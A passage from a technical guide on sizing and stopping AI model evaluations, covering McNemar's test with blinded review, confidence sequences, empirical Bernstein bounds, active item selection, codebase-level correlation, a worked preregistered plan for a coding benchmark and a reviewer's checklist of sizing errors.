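For a comparison, the evaluator can update the size midway and still keep an exact limit on false positives. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, worked out the method for a trial of two operations for childhood glaucoma. Partway through, a reviewer counts the patients for whom exactly one treatment succeeds, without learning which one, and uses the count to estimate ψ. The target gap stays the same. The second stage is then the smallest that gives at least 80% power, averaged over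 the number of disagreements it might produce.

Deciding whether to collect more data based only on the number of disagreements so far is safe. McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss if the treatments are equally good, and the number of tosses gives no information about how they landed. Every toss therefore stays fair, the total number of wins still follows the binomial distribution, and the exact test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5%. A reviewer who could see the wins might stop when a favored treatment was ahead and continue when it was behind, and the 5% limit would no longer be guaranteed.

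Schepers and colleagues simulated each design 10,000 times with a true gap of 15 points and a ψ of 0.20. Power was between 83.0% and 85.5%, slightly above the target, because the trials enrolled extra patients. If ψ were known from the start, a trial would need 72 patients. Reviewing the size after 15 patients led to an average total of 96, and reviewing it after 60 led to 79. Early estimates of ψ are noisy, and in these simulations the ones that were too low added many patients. This happened because the calculation fixed the share of disagreements that favor the better treatment at 87.5%, rather than fixing the gap, so a lower ψ meant that the trial needed more patients to produce enough disagreements. In a further simulation, ψ ranged from 0.175 to 0.30 with the gap held at 15 points, and power stayed between 81% and 85%. That simulation also used six-month results for patients whose final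 results were not yet available.

This is easy to copy in an AI evaluation, because a script can run both models and print only the number of disagreements. It must not print the two pass rates, since their difference shows which model leads. If the models disagree on 100 of the first 400 items, a test for a 3-point gap needs about 2,170 items at the observed disagreement rate, or about 2,560 at the upper end of that rate's 95% interval, both well below the ceiling of 4,357. The proof assumes independent items, so a test with families of related items also needs a correction for them.

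### Why repeated looks cause false positives

Many evaluators would rather watch the results come in and stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary significance test, this raises the false positive rate. Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each equal batch of results, stopping at the first significant one. The chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 8% with up to two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. It approaches 100% if the number of tests has no limit.

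Each look at the results is another opportunity for them to pass 1.96 standard errors by chance. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that such an interval has its stated reliability only when the number of questions is fixed in advance, and may lose it if the results determine when to stop.

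An evaluator who plans to check the results only a few times can use the Bonferroni correction. Running each of five planned checks at the 1% level keeps the total false-positive rate at or below 5%. To keep 80% power at the last check, the evaluator has to raise the maximum sample size by about half.

### A confidence sequence

With a *confidence sequence*, the evaluator can check the results as often as they like. It gives an interval after every item, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true pass rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

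One way to build it uses an imaginary bet against each possible pass rate m. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each score X, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m),

where the bettor has to choose λ before seeing X and can't risk more than the whole wealth. If m is the true pass rate, X − m averages zero, so no choice of λ makes the wealth grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence consists of all the values of m against which the wealth has not yet reached 20.

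The choice of λ affects only how fast wrong values drop out. For pass/fail scores, one simple rule treats the chance of a pass on the next item as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s and f are the passes and fails so far. The wealth against m is then

s! × f!/[(s + f + 1)! × mˢ × (1 − m)ᶠ].

If a model passes 42 of the first 60 items, the wealth against m = 0.5 is 20.4, and the evaluator can stop and conclude that the pass rate is above one half. A fixed-size test would need 47 items for 80% power at a true pass rate of 0.7. The option to stop early also widens the intervals. After 380 passes in 400 items, this confidence sequence runs from 0.900 to 0.980, while a Wilson interval for a fixed size of 400 runs from 0.924 to 0.967.

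*AdapBench* (2026) applies the betting method outside language models, to shorten tests of software speed. It reports a change once the whole confidence sequence lies outside a band of 3%. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the method to language models and splits the starting wealth between bets that the score is above the candidate value and bets that it is below. It also picks informative items and fills in the missing results with predictions. In experiments, it reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer items than other methods.

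These savings apply to a fixed list. To extend its interval from the list to the item population, *CELEUS* adds a Hoeffding margin that depends on the length of the whole list, so running more of the listed items does not reduce it. If half of the 5% error allowance went to this step, the margin for the coding team's 600 tasks would be 6.0 points, even if the tasks were independent. A team that takes its tasks in random order can avoid this margin by applying the simpler confidence sequence above directly to the population.

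Betting works for any scores between 0 and 1, so a team with families of equal size can place one bet per family, using the family's average score. The 120 codebases would then give 120 bets. If a model's pass rate is very close to the threshold, the test may never reach a verdict, so the plan still needs a maximum number of items.

### Replacing the range with the observed variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so its margin is the same at every pass rate. The *empirical Bernstein inequality*, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in this form in 2009, uses the variance V observed in the sample (with divisor n − 1). For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the margin is

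√(2V × ln(4/α)/n) + 7 × ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where α is the permitted error rate, here 0.05. The first term shrinks when the scores vary little. The second allows for the possibility that V is too low, and it keeps the margin above zero when V is zero. For a model that passes 20 items out of 20, that term alone is 54 points.

The next table gives the margins in percentage points for a model that passes 95% of items.

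| Items | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| 600 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The empirical Bernstein margin becomes narrower than the Hoeffding margin only after about 200 items. A margin of 3 points takes about 1,030 items with the empirical Bernstein inequality and 2,050 with Hoeffding's. But if the observed pass rate is between about 0.3 and 0.7, Hoeffding's inequality gives the narrower margin at every sample size. For plain pass/fail scores, exact binomial methods are better than either. The empirical Bernstein inequality is more useful for partial credit and for differences between scores.

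*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested whether models do better on a question's published wording than on new wordings, which might mean that they had seen the original in training. In one run with 200 questions, only 22 showed any difference. The margin for the difference, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.192 by Hoeffding's inequality, 0.155 by the empirical Bernstein inequality and 0.032 by the normal approximation.

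The narrowest margin is the least reliable when differences are rare. Opoku and Banahene calculated that, with 50 questions from one population with few differences, the usual nominal 95% interval contains the true value only 91% of the time. They therefore decided, before running any of the models they audited, to use Hoeffding's inequality whenever a test had fewer than 200 questions or fewer than 30 differences. These thresholds are rules of thumb, but a planner can adopt a similar rule for a pilot.

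The formula above applies when the evaluator looks at the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who plans several looks can divide α by the number of looks.

### Choosing items with earlier models' results

If many models have already taken a test, their results show which questions a new model is nearly certain to pass or fail, and running those questions adds little information. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses these earlier results in a method called *Factorized Active Querying*. The method describes each earlier model by a short list of numbers for its skills and each question by a matching list for the skills it requires. The two lists together give a predicted chance of passing. For a new model, the method updates the skill numbers after every answer and tends to pick questions whose outcome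 is hard to predict or whose answer would improve the predictions.

Picking questions this way would bias a plain average. Let N be the number of questions on the list, q the chance of picking a particular question, and p̂ the predicted chance of passing it. Each answer then gives the estimate

average of all N predictions + (score − p̂)/(N × q).

A question that is twice as likely to be picked gets half the weight, which removes the bias even if the predictions are wrong. Good predictions reduce the variance by making the differences between score and prediction small. The final result is the average of these estimates.

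Wu and colleagues tested the method on public results for about 4,400 models, using the older half as history and the newer half as new models. With complete histories, the method was as precise as uniform random sampling with four to five times as many questions, or the best competing method with 1.8 to 2.4 times as many. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by the method gave the same precision as about 7,500 random ones. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

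The comparison with random sampling probably overstates the gain. In Wu and colleagues' formula for random sampling, a separate random draw decides whether each question is included, and the estimate divides the number of passes by the planned sample size. Because the actual sample size varies, the variance is proportional to the pass rate μ instead of μ(1 − μ). Compared with a random sample of fixed size, a five-fold gain would shrink to about 3.5-fold at a pass rate of 0.3 and 2.5-fold at 0.5.

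The gain also depends on how many earlier results are available. With only 0.1% of them, the method had a modest advantage at most budgets and fell slightly behind the best competitor at the two largest. A new test has no earlier results, so the method has no basis for predicting which questions are harder and starts by sampling at random. Hsu and Shekhar combined such predictions with confidence sequences and found that, even with earlier results, uniform random sampling sometimes did better than their more elaborate rules.

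Some methods choose items from their text alone. *Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 18 language datasets. The best results came within 1% of the full test's score with up to 95% fewer human-labeled items, but no method was best everywhere. The paper's stopping rule is to stop when a weighted and an unweighted estimate of the score nearly agree, which gives no guarantee about the error. As written, the rule would stop after a single item if the model failed it, because both estimates would be zero.

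The coding team can use past results to choose items only after a number of models have attempted its 600 tasks. This could save the cost of running later models on every task, but the team would already have paid to write them all. The resulting intervals would describe performance on those 600 tasks, and having only 120 codebases would still limit what the team could conclude about other tasks.

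## A worked plan and the checks a reviewer can make

The coding team has 600 tasks, five in each of 120 codebases, and no results yet. It wants to estimate model A's pass rate, show that a smaller model, C, passes fewer than 10% of such tasks, and find out whether A is better than a third model, B. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to decide a test's purpose before developing or running it. The team will use the same tasks for all three purposes, but each purpose needs its own calculation.

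All three aims concern coding tasks in general, so the codebases are a sample and family effects matter. The team has to assume a value for ρ_f. Published values range from about 0.04 for tasks from one repository to about 0.9 for questions from one maintenance rule. The team chooses 0.28, the value that Miller's results imply for the same math problem in ten languages. Five different tasks on one codebase are probably less alike than ten translations of one problem, so 0.28 is fairly cautious, but it is a judgment, and the true value could be higher.

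### The pass rates of A and C

The table gives the worst-case margin for A's pass rate and the chance of showing that C passes fewer than 10% of tasks if C's true pass rate is 5%.

| ρ_f | Effective number of tasks | Margin for A | Power for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 4.0 points | over 99% |
| 0.28 | 283 | 5.8 points | about 94% |
| 1 | 120 | 8.9 points | about 60% |

Only the last row holds regardless of the correlation. If the team wanted a margin of 5 points, it could add tasks to its existing codebases or prepare new ones. If preparing a codebase takes as much work as writing ten tasks, adding five tasks to each existing codebase would take as much work as creating 40 new codebases with five tasks each. At ρ_f = 0.28, the extra tasks would lower the margin from 5.8 to 5.3 points, and the new codebases would lower it to 5.0. The new codebases would also lower the worst-case margin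 from 8.9 to 7.7 points, while the extra tasks would leave it unchanged. At ρ_f = 0.74, the value Qiu measured for math templates, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

Model C needs about 184 independent tasks. The test provides enough at ρ_f = 0.28 but falls short once ρ_f exceeds roughly 0.5. In the worst case, a model passes either all five tasks in a codebase or none, so the team could clear C only if C passed the tasks in six codebases or fewer. A model with a true pass rate of 10% would be cleared 3.8% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 5% would be cleared 61% of the time.

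If the analysis accounts for the correlation, a high correlation is therefore more likely to leave the team without a verdict than to give it a wrong one. The effective number of 283 is useful for planning, but Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against using it to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a *beta-binomial* interval, which accounts for the correlation by letting each family have its own pass rate.

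If C passes none of the tasks, the team can draw a stronger conclusion. With 95% confidence, it can exclude a pass rate of 0.5% or more if the tasks are independent, and of 2.5% or more in the worst case.

### The comparison of A and B

For the comparison, the family effect is the correlation between the A-minus-B score differences on two tasks from the same codebase. This correlation is high if A is much better than B on some codebases and much worse on others. The table shows the smallest gap, in percentage points, that the test can detect with 80% power.

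| Correlation of differences within a codebase | No assumption about ρ_m | ρ_m not negative | Variance of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.036 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.28 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 12.8 |

The value of 0.036 is the highest among the MMLU-Pro pairs in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, where the median was 0.001. Five tasks built around one codebase may have more in common than questions on one subject, so the team should not count on a value as low as 0.036.

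The plan can get a safer figure from its assumption about single scores. If ρ_f is at most 0.28 for both models and their overall scores are not negatively correlated, the variance of the gap is at most the sum of the variances of the two scores. The smallest detectable gap is then at most 11.7 points, however the differences are correlated.

### What the team decides

The team accepts the wider margin of 5.8 points for A because it is enough to distinguish a mediocre coding model from a good one. A guaranteed margin of 5 points would take 385 codebases, more than three times as many as the team has.

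The team also doesn't promise to detect small gaps between A and B. With the same assumptions, 80% power for a 5-point gap would take about 3,320 tasks in 664 codebases, so the team plans for a 12-point gap instead. The test may still detect a gap of about 6 points if the models disagree on a quarter of the tasks and the correlation of their differences is 0.036.

Model C is the harder case. Adding 64 codebases with five tasks each would bring the total to 184 codebases and give the test about 80% power whatever the correlation, but it would take as much work as 960 single tasks. Before doing that work, the team can run a pilot on tasks it has already written, which takes only computing time.

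The pilot should consist of whole codebases, as Miller recommends, so that it captures the correlation within each one. It should also include enough of them, and Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. Qiu used pilots to predict how much a score's standard deviation would grow when 100 math problems came from only ten templates. The prediction errors mostly fell between −38% and +20% with pilots built from six original questions, and between −11% and +16% with 15.

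The team will use 60 codebases because it has to answer a more demanding question, whether ρ_f is below 0.5. By a standard approximation, a pilot of that size estimates a ρ_f of 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.06. The team will write the extra codebases if the upper end of the 95% interval for ρ_f is above 0.5. Under this rule, it would write them unnecessarily about 7% of the time if the true value is 0.28, and would almost certainly write them if the true value is 0.74.

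Models A and B have to stand in for C in this pilot because a model with a pass rate of 5% would pass only about 15 of the 300 pilot tasks, too few to estimate its correlation well. The substitution is a weak point, because ρ_f depends on the model as well as on the tasks. ρ_f mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 among the systems that Qiu examined on SWE-bench Verified, although De Silva and colleagues found values between 0.87 and 0.91 for all 30 of their models. The team will use the higher of the two estimates from A and B, and accepts that C may still get no verdict.

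### The plan statement

A plan limits later choices only if the team fixes it before the first run and describes it in enough detail for others to check. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* is a guideline for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to treatments. It requires enough detail to reproduce the sample-size calculation, including the assumed correlations within groups.

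*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how much else an evaluator can decide before testing. Its researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered their data, 11 configurations, decoding settings, rules for reading and excluding outputs, outcome measures and thresholds. Later, they tested six models released after registration.

Such a plan needs its own document. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for published results but leaves pilots and commitments made before a run to separate preregistration. The paper also reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric it examined lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, so the coding team attaches its exact settings to the plan.

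The team's statement could read as follows.

> We wrote this plan before any model attempted a task. We have 600 tasks in 120 codebases. We treat the codebases as a sample of those we might have used, and each codebase as one family. Each model attempts each task once, with the attached settings, and passes if its code succeeds on all our hidden checks. Before the pilot, we try every checking script on a reference solution and repair any that fail. We exclude no tasks after that. For model A, we will report the pass rate with a 95% interval based on codebase totals. We expect a margin of at most 5.8 points if ρ_f is 0.28, and at most 8.9 points in the worst case. We will conclude that model C passes fewer than 10% of such tasks if the upper end of a one-sided 95% beta-binomial interval is below 10%. If C's true rate is 5%, we have about 94% power at ρ_f = 0.28 and about 60% in the worst case.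 We will compare A and B with a two-sided paired test at the 5% level, using codebase totals of the differences. We have 80% power for a 12-point gap if ρ_f is at most 0.28 for both models and their scores are not negatively correlated. We first run A and B on 60 random codebases. A script reports only the interval for each model's ρ_f and the number of tasks on which the models disagree. If either interval extends above 0.5, we write 64 more codebases with five tasks each. We then run all remaining tasks. The pilot results count towards the final scores.

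The script hides the pass rates so that nobody learns which model leads. The number of disagreements does not affect the size of this test, but it gives the team an early idea of how small a gap the finished test can detect.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find most sizing errors from the counts of tasks, families and attempts, the assumed correlations, and the stated margin or detectable gap.

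1. *Using 1/4 as the variance of a difference.* The sign is a comparison sized at about 785 items for a 5-point gap, or 2,181 for a 3-point gap, with no mention of a correlation or disagreement rate. The coding team would make this error if it promised to detect a 5.7-point gap. Leaving out the second model's variance has a similar effect, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that two widely used programs, G\*Power and R's pwr package, make that mistake easy.

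2. *Counting attempts as items.* Here the sample size behind the standard error is larger than the number of tasks, and is often an exact multiple of it. The same error can occur when a model grades one answer several times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an answer were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A reviewer should also check that the numerator and denominator count the same thing. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Dividing four by the 1,640 responses would give neither the share of harmful prompts nor the share of harmful responses.

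3. *Ignoring families.* The report mentions shared passages, templates or codebases, but its worst-case margin is exactly 0.98/√n, where n is the number of items. For the coding team, that would be 4.0 points. Ignoring families can also produce a false ranking. De Silva and colleagues found that their three leading models, which were within a point of one another, were not statistically separable once they allowed for questions that came from the same rule. Tests that treated the questions as independent gave p-values about a third as large as they should have been.

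4. *Leaving a correlation unstated.* A reviewer can't reproduce the sample size from the numbers given, or can reproduce it only by guessing a value for ρ_f, ρ_m or ψ. When Singh audited published claims that compressed models matched their originals, the paper on a method called GPTQ had 1,838 test items but gave no disagreement rate. With an assumed rate of 0.130, Singh's formula required 2,010 items, but at any rate below about 0.119 the 1,838 would have been enough. Medical researchers have the same habit. Rutterford, Taljaard and colleagues (2013), in *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials*, reviewed 166 trials and found that only 52% gave a within-group correlation. Only 12% reported both the planned value and the one they observed, which later planners could have used.

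5. *Quoting a margin for the wrong aim.* One sign is a single model's margin next to a claim about two models. The coding team's 5.8-point margin for A does not mean that it can detect a 5.8-point gap between A and B. Kaur shows how far apart two aims can be for AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, the set is large enough to exclude a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. But it has only 23% power to detect that one model's harm rate is 0.5% when another's is 1%. A second sign is a margin for a fixed list next to a claim about tasks in general. NIST's *New Report* on its comparison of 22 models notes that some pairs may differ significantly on the listed questions but not over the wider population.

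6. *Sizing the test for one method and analyzing it with another.* The plan and the results name different intervals or tests. A team that writes 385 items for a 5-point margin under the normal approximation, then reports a Hoeffding interval, gets a margin of 6.9 points. For model C, replacing the one-sided 95% interval with a two-sided one raises the required number of independent tasks from 184 to about 238. Switching methods after seeing the results is worse, because it lets the evaluator choose the verdict. On HellaSwag, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports a p-value of 0.049 with the bell-curve version of McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact version.
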